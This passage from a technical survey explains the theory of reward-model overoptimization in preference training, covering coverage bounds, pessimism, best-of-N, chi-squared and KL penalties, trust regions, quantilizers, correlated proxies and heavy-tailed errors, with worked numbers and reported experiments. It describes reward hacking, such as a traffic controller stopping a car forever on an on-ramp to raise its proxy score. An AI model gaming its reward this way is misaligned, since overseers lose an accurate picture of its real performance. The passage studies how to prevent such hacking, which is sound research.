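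The proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues shows how coverage limits the loss from missing ratings in a simple case with $S$ separate prompts and rewards between 0 and 1. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often a prompt arises and how often the data pair it with the comparator's action. With $N$ ratings, the prompts that have no rating of that action reduce expected reward by at most $4SC/(9N)$. For 1,000 prompts, $C = 10$ and 100,000 ratings, this bound is 0.044. Noise in the existing ratings adds further terms.

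### Comparisons and the confidence ellipsoid

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extends the argument to pairwise comparisons. It assumes the reward is $\theta\cdot\phi$, a weighted sum of known features $\phi$ with unknown weights $\theta$. In a language model, the features would be the output of the network with its last layer removed.

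A comparison gives information about $\theta$ only along the difference between the two responses' features. If $x_i$ is that difference in comparison $i$, the matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top$$

records how strongly the $n$ comparisons tested each direction. The confidence set consists of all $\theta$ with

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta) \le f^2, \qquad f = c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

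Here $\hat\theta$ is the maximum likelihood fit, obtained by minimizing the comparison loss from the first section. There are $d$ features, $B$ limits the length of $\theta$, $\lambda$ is a small stabilizing constant, and $c$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that many comparisons tested and long in the others. For a policy with average features $\bar\phi$, the worst case has a closed form:

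$$(\bar\phi - v)\cdot\hat\theta \;-\; f\,\big\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi - v)\big\rVert.$$

The vector $v$ sets the zero point, which comparisons cannot determine. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature because it is the same in both. With $v = 0$, the deduction for either response therefore grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks, but with $v = (1,0)$ the first feature cancels and the norm in the deduction is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

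The constant $\gamma$ accounts for how little another comparison adds to an estimate of the score gap when one response already wins nearly every time. If two scores can differ by up to $D$, then $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{D}+e^{-D})$. This is 1/4 for evenly matched responses and about 1/44 for a gap of 3.74, the gap between A and C. Since $f$ depends on $\gamma^2 n$, the bound requires about 120 times as many comparisons at the larger gap for the same precision.

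### How one unlucky comparison defeats maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action case in which the plain fit fails no matter how much data there is. The true weights on the two relevant features are −1 and 0.1.

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $n-1$ against action 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | $n-1$ against action 1, one against action 3 |
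| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | one against action 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

Action 4 is the best. In the single comparison between actions 2 and 3, the worse action is preferred about 27 percent of the time. When this happens, maximum likelihood typically gives the first feature a positive weight and ranks action 1 or 2 highest, so the policy loses at least 1. Further comparisons of actions 1 and 2 cannot correct this error, because both actions have the same first feature. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$.

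In the pessimistic version, the norm for the first feature grows as $\sqrt n$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in $f$, so the deduction for actions 1 and 2 never shrinks. For action 4, the norm stays near 1, so its deduction shrinks, and with high probability the loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this kind of rate by more than a constant factor.

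With enough data, the pessimistic choice here is an action that no rater has seen. Action 4 differs from action 3 exactly as action 1 differs from action 2, so the ratings cover it if the reward is linear. The theory defines coverage by feature directions, so coverage extends to unrated actions only where the linear assumption holds.

### The price of coverage

When the reward model is a network with no usable ellipsoid, one can still bound its error with the coverage coefficient. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the size of the reward error at response $y$. Multiplying and dividing by the reference probability, and then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives the bound used in the first section:

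$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Delta(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\Delta(y) \le \sqrt{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)^{2}}\;\sqrt{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Delta(y)^2} = \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a coverage coefficient of 100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the bound is $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, half of a reward scale from 0 to 1. An error this large is possible. Suppose the learned reward is 0.5 too high on 1 percent of the reference policy's responses and exact on the rest. The root-mean-square error is then $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.25} = 0.05$. A policy that produces only the overrated responses, in their original proportions, has a coverage coefficient of 100 and a mean error of 0.5.

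No algorithm can avoid this shortfall in every case. Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, and any coverage level $C$ from 16 up to the largest the reference policy allows, there is a case in which the algorithm falls short of some comparator with coverage coefficient at most $C$ by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With the same numbers, this lower bound is 0.125.

The proof uses a learned reward that is zero everywhere, so the algorithm can't use it to tell which policies are better. If the algorithm returns a policy far from the reference policy, some true reward within the error budget makes staying close better. If it returns a policy close to the reference, a different true reward within the same budget makes moving away better. The construction lets true rewards take any real value, so the worst case could be milder if rewards were restricted to a fixed scale.

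The 0.5 bounds the average error in a given policy's scores, whereas the 0.125 is a loss of true reward that no algorithm can rule out. To reduce the 0.125 to 0.01 at the same coverage, the root-mean-square error would have to fall from 0.05 to 0.004. If error falls as the inverse square root of the number of ratings, this would take about 156 times as many ratings.

### Why best-of-N gets worse

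The coverage coefficient of best-of-N selection is at most N. The method can return a response only if that response is among the N draws, so no density ratio exceeds N. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on its mean error is therefore $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound is 0.2 at N = 16 and reaches 1, the whole scale, at N = 400.

A small N has its own cost, because the draws may include nothing as good as the comparator's responses. Huang and colleagues combine the two effects. With rewards between 0 and $R$, and up to a constant factor, the loss against a comparator with coverage coefficient $C$ is at most

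$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt N,$$

provided N is large enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with $R = 1$, $C = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the best N is about 34 and the bound is 0.44. The quantity $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ is only 0.11.

A tighter proof could not close the gap. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, and others where even the ideal N leaves a loss of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. In the latter cases, making the reward model eight times as accurate reduces the loss only fourfold. The difficulty is that N sets both how many candidates there are to choose from and how far into the tail the search goes. Best-of-N matches the best possible rate, up to a logarithm, if the comparator's largest density ratio is small as well as its average one. Even then, N needs tuning, and the right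 value can differ from prompt to prompt.

### A chi-squared penalty at sampling time

Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs with an algorithm they call inference-time pessimism. It aims to sample from the policy that maximizes the learned reward minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence (with their factor of one half). That policy is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

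where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The density ratio rises linearly with the score, while under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. For A, B and C at $\beta = 1$, the formula gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.48 and 0.39, compared with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 under the KL penalty. A given $\beta$ does not mean the same strength in both formulas, but the shapes differ in a way that matters for errors. If C's score were another 3 points too high, C would make up 65 percent of the output under the chi-squared penalty and 98 percent under the KL penalty.

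The algorithm draws N responses, sorts their scores and solves for $\lambda$. It then goes through a set of draws, accepts each with probability equal to its target density ratio divided by $M = (R-\lambda)/\beta$, an upper bound on that ratio, and outputs the first response it accepts. Up to logarithms, about $R/\beta$ draws are enough. Further draws only bring the output distribution closer to the same target, so a larger N doesn't move the policy into the tail. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $R/\beta$ is 10, while rejection sampling from the KL-penalized policy can take at least $e^{10}$ draws, about 22,000.

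Up to a constant factor, the loss against a comparator with coverage coefficient $C$ is at most

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \varepsilon^2/\beta.$$

Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt C$ makes the three terms equal, and their total then matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The bound can still be uninformative. At $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each term is 0.5 and the total is 1.5, which exceeds the whole scale from 0 to 1. At $C = 5$, each term is 0.11 and the total is about 0.34. Choosing $\beta$ this way also requires knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer usually doesn't.

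Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where the gold reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They generated about 20,000 responses per problem from each of several language models and scored them with four reward models. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N accuracy rose with N and then fell, while the learned score kept climbing. The accuracy of inference-time pessimism with a tuned $\beta$ kept rising. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy for best-of-N with N = 8,192 and for pessimism with the best $\beta$ they found.

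| Reference policy | Weakest reward model, best-of-N | Weakest reward model, pessimism | Strongest reward model, best-of-N | Strongest reward model, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.61 | +0.87 | +13.12 | +12.44 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.06 | +0.25 | +5.87 | +4.79 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.35 | +5.20 | +30.49 | +29.66 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.10 | +4.15 | +63.69 | +53.19 |

The comparison favors pessimism because its setting was tuned, while best-of-N ran at a fixed and very large N. Huang and colleagues report that the two methods perform similarly when N is tuned as well. They suspect that this is because answers are either right or wrong. The ideal policy then spreads its probability over the correct answers in their original proportions, so its largest density ratio equals its average one, and best-of-N is already near optimal in that case.

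With the strongest reward model, best-of-N performed best for all four policies. On one problem examined closely, the highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring right one, so a large N could only help. A pessimistic deduction doesn't help when the reward model makes no harmful errors in the tail. The experiment thus supports pessimism mainly as a safeguard for a developer who doesn't know how good the reward model is or where to stop increasing N.

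### Building pessimism into preference training

A developer can also apply the chi-squared penalty during training. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization, and propose chi-squared preference optimization, a one-line change to direct preference optimization. The change replaces a policy's implied score for a response, $\beta\log z$ plus a constant for the prompt, with $\beta(z+\log z)$ plus a constant, where $z$ is the density ratio. At $\beta = 1$, a response that scores 5 points above one with $z = 1$ has a density ratio of 148 under the original formula and about 4.5 under the new one. The same preference data therefore moves the policy much less toward rare responses, and the method's guarantee depends on single-policy coverage.

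That guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the rated responses. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set, they came from a pool of models including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* removes this assumption with a method called PEPO. PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ disjoint parts and trains a policy on each. It then corrects each policy's probabilities for scale, gives every response the lowest of its $L$ corrected values, and renormalizes. A response can only get a high probability if all the policies give it one. To sample, one draws a response from a single policy and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest corrected value divided by that policy's corrected value. Sampling takes more attempts on prompts where the policies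 disagree.

The proof covers only the tabular case, where each of $|\mathcal X|$ prompts and $|\mathcal A|$ responses is a separate item and nothing learned about one carries over to another. With $N$ comparisons and rewards up to $R$, the loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2}{N}},$$

up to logarithms and powers of $R$. With 1,000 prompts and 10 responses to each, $|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2$ is already 100,000. For the more than $10^{939}$ possible 200-token texts, the bound has no content. The theorem also requires $L = \tfrac72\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$ policies, which for such texts is more than 15,000.

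The experiments that avoided overoptimization used two or three policies and combined them token by token. The combined policies had win rates against the starting model of 76.1 percent for Llama-3-8B and 87.2 percent for Mistral-7B, compared with 70.7 and 82.8 percent for chi-squared preference optimization. These results are encouraging for the method, but the theorem does not explain them. The paper leaves open whether any method of this type can have such a guarantee for general policy classes when the data distribution is unknown.

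### When the true reward is outside the class

All of these guarantees depend on assumptions that we cannot fully check from the ratings. In the four-action example, suppose raters like the second feature only when the first is present, so that the true value of action 4 is −2. The comparisons between actions 1 and 2 do not change. The ellipsoid still narrows around a weight of 0.1 for the second feature, and the pessimistic choice is still action 4, which now loses 2 compared with action 3. More data shrinks the deduction but does not reduce the error.

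As with the hull, the guaranteed score can keep rising with distance from the data. If action 4 has a positive worst case with $v = 0$, an action with features (0,10) has a worst case ten times as high. An ellipsoid therefore penalizes directions that raters seldom tested, but it doesn't limit how far a policy can go in a well-tested one. If raters want a moderate amount of the feature, as with politeness or length, the pessimistic policy will overshoot that amount even though its score is certified.

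If the true reward lies outside the class but some function in the confidence set stays within $m$ of it everywhere, the bound on the loss rises by at most $2m$, so a small departure has a limited effect, as it did for the hull. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, such as neural networks, but the extended bound contains a term, proportional to the curvature of the reward in its parameters, that remains even with unlimited comparisons. They leave removing this term as an open problem. Their linear theory covers a network only if its features stay fixed while the last layer trains, and they note that InstructGPT, the OpenAI system they take as their model, could also train its features.

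### When the confidence set is wrong

If the confidence set is too narrow, the policy again chooses a response whose score is overestimated. With a margin of 1 instead of 3.2, C's lower bound would be 2.74 and the pessimistic choice would be C, whose true score is 0.69. If the margins are too wide, the policy sticks to familiar responses and gives up reward. The relative sizes of the margins matter most, because subtracting the same margin from every response leaves the ranking unchanged, and the pessimistic choice is then the same as the choice based on raw scores.

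For linear rewards, the theory gives the shape of the margins but not their size, because the constant $c$ is unspecified and $B$ is a guess. It also assumes that comparisons are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model. For neural networks, developers use approximations such as disagreement among several reward models or conservative value learning, but the proof does not cover these.

In the coverage bounds, $\varepsilon$ serves as the confidence set. It can be estimated as an average over prompts from held-out ratings of the reference policy's own responses. This average is enough to bound the average loss, because applying Cauchy–Schwarz again gives $\sqrt{\bar C\,\bar\varepsilon^2}$, with both quantities averaged over prompts. But it does not show that the error is small on any particular prompt. If $\varepsilon^2$ averages 0.0025 over 1,000 prompts, one of them could have a mean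 squared error of 1 and account for 40 percent of the total.

### When no good policy is covered

If the data cover only mediocre behavior, the guarantee still holds but is weak. If C's score of 3.74 were correct, the pessimistic choice would still be B, losing 2.35 in reward, and since nobody collects new ratings, nobody would discover the mistake. The formula that sets the deductions can also be used to choose which ratings to collect. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking raters to compare the pair of responses whose feature difference has the largest norm $\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi(a_1)-\phi(a_2))\rVert$. In the four-action example, that means collecting more comparisons between actions whose first features differ, such as 2 and 3, rather than between 1 and 2.

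## What can be proved about staying close to a reference policy

Pessimism lowers the scores of poorly covered behavior. Another approach keeps the scores unchanged and limits how far the policy can move from one that developers already trust. This requires no new ratings, only a comparison of the two policies' probabilities, and it is standard in reinforcement learning on language models. However, the best-known guarantee for it assumes that the reward is correct.

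### Trust regions

In a task with many steps, an optimizer judges actions using data from the states that the current policy visits. A new policy visits other states, where those judgments may be wrong. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) starts from a worst-case bound. If value estimates are off by up to $\varepsilon$, a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate can lose as much as $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and estimates off by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss can be as large as 0.9.

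Their remedy, conservative policy iteration, mixes a little of the new policy $\pi'$ into the old one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi'.$$

The advantage of an action is how much more future reward it brings than the old policy's average action in the same state. Let $\mathbb A$ be the average advantage of the actions $\pi'$ takes, over the states the old policy visits. If $\mathbb A$ is positive and rewards are at most $R$, then following $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb A/(4R)$, and the old policy otherwise, guarantees an improvement of at least $\mathbb A^2/(8R)$. For $\mathbb A = 0.1$, $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the new policy follows $\pi'$ in one of every 400 actions on average, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

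Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extend the result from mixtures to any pair of policies. Let $L(\pi_{\text{new}})$ be the expected reward that the new policy would earn if it still visited the old policy's states. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}}),$$

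where $\varepsilon$ is now the largest advantage in absolute value, and $D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. For the old policy itself, the right-hand side equals its true expected reward. A policy that maximizes the right-hand side is therefore never worse than the old one.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the coefficient is 39,600, which would allow only tiny steps. The practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence per update. Schulman and colleagues call this average a heuristic, but *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proves that a suitable limit on it still bounds the worst-case loss. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (2023) describes how proximal policy optimization (PPO) simplifies the constraint further by clipping the ratio of an action's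 new probability to its old one. Once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that raises the objective, clipping removes any further gain.

The penalty in the bound covers the error from a change in visited states. Everything else in the bound comes from the reward function the developer supplies. If that function is a learned reward, the theorem guarantees only that the proxy reward will not fall, so a training run can satisfy the bound at every update and still overoptimize, lowering the gold reward.

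*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) both build current language-model methods on this bound. The second paper applies it to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer, so it is more reasonable to treat the reward as correct. When a whole response counts as one action, $\gamma$ is effectively zero and the penalty vanishes, because an update cannot change which prompts arrive. A step limit then mainly guards against sampling noise in the estimates.

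### Small steps can go a long way

Limiting how far each update moves the policy does not limit its total distance from the reference. Take responses A, B and C again, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose each update maximizes the learned reward minus $\beta = 10$ times the KL divergence from the previous policy. Each update then multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/10}$ and rescales, and no update moves the policy by more than 0.013 nats. After 10 updates, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the same as a single update with $\beta = 1$ would give. After 30, C has a probability of 0.997. In general, $k$ such updates have the same effect as one update from the reference with coefficient $\beta/k$, so the effective penalty shrinks as training continues.

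Clipping has the same weakness. Even if every update kept all ratios below 1.2, a response could become about 9,100 times as likely after 50 updates.

A KL penalty against a fixed reference policy limits the total distance the optimal policy can move from it. The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so the optimal policy's expected learned reward must be higher by at least $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$. If learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $1/\beta$, or 10 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, however long training lasts.

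But a small KL divergence doesn't rule out an enormous density ratio. Song, Swamy and colleagues calculate in *The Importance of Online Data* that a policy $\pi$ within $\kappa$ nats of the reference can have a ratio as large as $e^{\kappa/\pi(y)}$ at a response $y$. With a limit of 1 nat and a response that makes up 1 percent of the policy's output, this is $e^{100}$, more than $10^{43}$. Their guarantee for online reinforcement learning therefore has to assume that every policy within the KL limit has reasonably small density ratios.

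The optimizer also has to measure the penalty on the policy's own samples. Direct preference optimization applies its penalty only to recorded responses, and Song and colleagues give an example where this fails. There are three possible responses, and the reference policy never produces the third. Suppose the trained policy's implied scores for the other two are each too low by 0.05. At $\beta = 0.1$, those two responses keep only $e^{-0.5} \approx 61$ percent of the probability. The remaining 39 percent goes to the third, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite. Reinforcement learning that samples from the policy would detect this at once.

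### Quantilizers

One can also limit the density ratio directly. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the actions of a reference distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

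$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac1q \sum_a D(a)\,c(a),$$

where $D$ is the reference distribution and $Q$ the quantilizer's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the case of $q = 1\%$, where the expected cost is at most 100 times that of the reference distribution. If one reference response in 10,000 is harmful, at most 1 percent of the quantilizer's responses are. If one in 100 is harmful, all of them could be.

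This guarantee is unusually robust because it holds even when the cost is unknown. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy with the same maximum density ratio as a quantilizer has a better worst case, as long as the proxy can overrate behavior without limit but underrate it only by a bounded amount. Best-of-100 obeys the same cost bound as a 1 percent quantilizer, since its density ratios never exceed 100. A KL limit doesn't guarantee that bound. A 1 percent quantilizer is 4.6 nats from its reference, but a limit of 4.6 nats also allows a density ratio of 20,000 on half the output.

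For a reward model, the natural cost function is the absolute error. At $q = 1\%$, the quantilizer bound limits the average error to 100 times the reference policy's mean absolute error, while the coverage bound from the previous section limits it to 10 times the root-mean-square error. The quantilizer bound is tighter when errors are rare and large. If the model overrates one response in 10,000 by 0.5 and is right about the rest, the quantilizer bound is 0.005 and the coverage bound is 0.05. The coverage bound is tighter when errors are spread evenly over all responses.

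It matters that the cost cannot be negative. Carey writes true performance as the proxy reward plus an unknown remainder, and assumes that the remainder averages at least $-k$ under the reference distribution and never exceeds $c$. The quantilizer's true reward can then fall short of its proxy reward by up to

$$\frac kq + \frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}.$$

With $q = 0.01$, $k = 0.001$ and $c = 0$, the shortfall is at most 0.1. With $c = 0.01$ it can reach 1.09, because slightly underrating ordinary behavior can offset, in the average, severely overrating the top 1 percent. If the proxy can underrate behavior without limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. A developer should therefore check the average absolute error, since the average net error can be small even when the top of the ranking is badly wrong.

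Carey tested quantilizers in three modified game environments, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human runs in each. The quantilizers beat a standard reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot environment, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including video pinball, the only environment where the guarantee applied. They only approximated the ideal distribution from samples, and the top 1 percent of 380 pinball games is about four games.

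Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee quickly. Ten choices at $q = 1\%$ allow a density ratio of up to $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ over the whole sequence. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilizers do badly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to long tasks with a polynomial-time algorithm, assuming that costs are independent.

### When the proxy correlates with the true reward

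Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound on the true reward. They call a reward function a correlated proxy if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Outside those states and actions, the two rewards can differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

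Let $J$ and $\tilde J$ be the expected true and proxy rewards, and let $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. For any policy that visits nothing the reference policy never visits,

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma} \ge \frac1\rho\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

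Here $\chi^2$ compares the two policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state–action pair. To prove the bound, we rescale the proxy reward to $\tilde Z$ and the true reward to $Z$, so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Under that policy, the difference $\tilde Z - \rho Z$ has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of this difference by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true-reward term, $\rho Z$.

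The policy that assigns probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to A, B and C has a chi-squared divergence of 4.05 from the reference policy. The learned score of C is 3.74. The table shows the theorem's result for two possible true scores.

| True score of C | Correlation | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.62 | at least +0.24 | +0.28 |
| 0 | 0.34 | at least −0.16 | −0.14 |

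The bound is close in both rows, and it correctly fails to promise an improvement in the second, where the policy is reward hacking.

To use the theorem, a developer maximizes the proxy reward minus $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The standardized proxy gain cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the guarantee is positive only if the gain is more than $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of that maximum. The gain must therefore be more than 60 percent of the maximum at a correlation of 0.8, and more than 87 percent at 0.5. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the guarantee never rises above zero. Maximizing the guarantee then returns the reference policy or an equally safe one, which prevents reward hacking but achieves no certified gain.

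The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' actions in each state, not the states they reach. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement. In their counterexample, a policy doubles the small chance of moving from a good state to a bad one it can never leave. If that chance rises from 1 to 2 percent per step, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the KL divergence in the good state is only 0.004 nats, but the discounted time spent in the good state falls by a third. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, the two ways of measuring divergence give the same result. They differ once an agent uses tools or holds a conversation whose next turn depends on someone else.

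### Experiments in four settings

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in three simulators and on a language model. In traffic control, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short commutes. An optimizer without a penalty stopped a car on the on-ramp forever so that highway traffic could flow. In pandemic control, the proxy left out the political downsides of some decisions. In blood glucose control, it gave the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health. For the language model, the proxy was a small reward model and the "true" reward was a much larger one, so this result measures agreement between two networks rather than agreement with people.

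The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength. Higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
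| KL on visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions |
| Chi-squared on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

The runs without a penalty still limited the size of each policy update. In the three simulators, PPO's target KL divergence was 0.001 to 0.02 per update, yet the policies ended far below the reference. These runs show directly that small steps can add up to reward hacking.

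In glucose control, comparing visited states rather than actions accounted for nearly all the difference in results. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference in its actions while the patient's glucose drifts out of the healthy range. The choice of divergence mattered less. In pandemic control, a KL penalty on visited states alone gave the best result of any penalty, −10.24. For the language model, a separate judge preferred the chi-squared policies to the reference in 52.0 to 54.0 percent of comparisons across the five runs. With the KL penalty, the range was 11.9 to 53.8 percent because the policy in one run hacked the reward.

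The experiments support penalties of this form better than they support the theorem's rule for setting their strength. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at the strength that did best on the true reward, which a developer would not have. In traffic control, the best strength for the chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions was a fifth of $\tilde\sigma$, which the theorem would prescribe only for a correlation of 0.98. The researchers also had to estimate the divergence with a second network, trained to distinguish the two policies' behavior, and clip its output for stability. Clipping caps the penalty on the most unusual behavior, where it must be largest for the proof to hold.

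### Heavy-tailed errors

The case against KL penalties is strongest when reward errors can be extremely large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of it exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

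Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for every $t$ above 1. A new policy makes an error above 10,000 once in a thousand responses, instead of once in a trillion, and otherwise copies the reference. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference. If it instead makes an error above a million once in 100,000 responses, the gain is at least as large and the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. In both cases the true reward hardly changes, because nearly every response still comes from the reference distribution. Kwa and colleagues show that the result also holds for language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

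Limiting the chi-squared divergence, which is stronger than the KL divergence, prevents this. In the same example, the chi-squared divergence rises from about a million to 100 million as the KL divergence shrinks. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can increase by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The standard deviation here is 0.87, so raising the average error by 10 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 133. This bound requires only that the error have finite variance under the reference policy, as many heavy-tailed distributions do.

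Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed, limiting KL divergence also limits the average error. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

Measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward distributions of current models have light tails, but the evidence is thin. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal, while the results for random token sequences were ambiguous. A sample of that size reveals little about events rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences directly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would add 13.35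 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy and raise the average reward by about 0.02. This is reassuring for that model and search method, but later reward models or a stronger search could give different results.

Developers can also bound the reward, which rules out the unlimited case but not ordinary overoptimization. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference policy's usual responses all score 0.5, and one worthless response, which it produces once in a million draws, scores 1. With a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.05$, the worthless response makes up 2 percent of the optimized output, and at $\beta = 0.03$ it makes up 95 percent. The bound has to apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues show that bounding the average reward instead allows the original failure, since a few extreme scores can push the bounded average close to its maximum with almost no increase in KL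 divergence.

### When the reference policy only imitates people

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues raised a different objection, which does not depend on extreme rewards. The reference policy is usually a model that imitates people, and an imitator cannot be certain what a person would never do. Suppose it has seen 10,000 actions and none were of a certain kind. Laplace's rule, a standard estimate, puts the probability that the next action is of that kind at 1 in 10,002. A policy that takes such an action is 9.2 nats from the imitator, but infinitely far from a person who would never take it.

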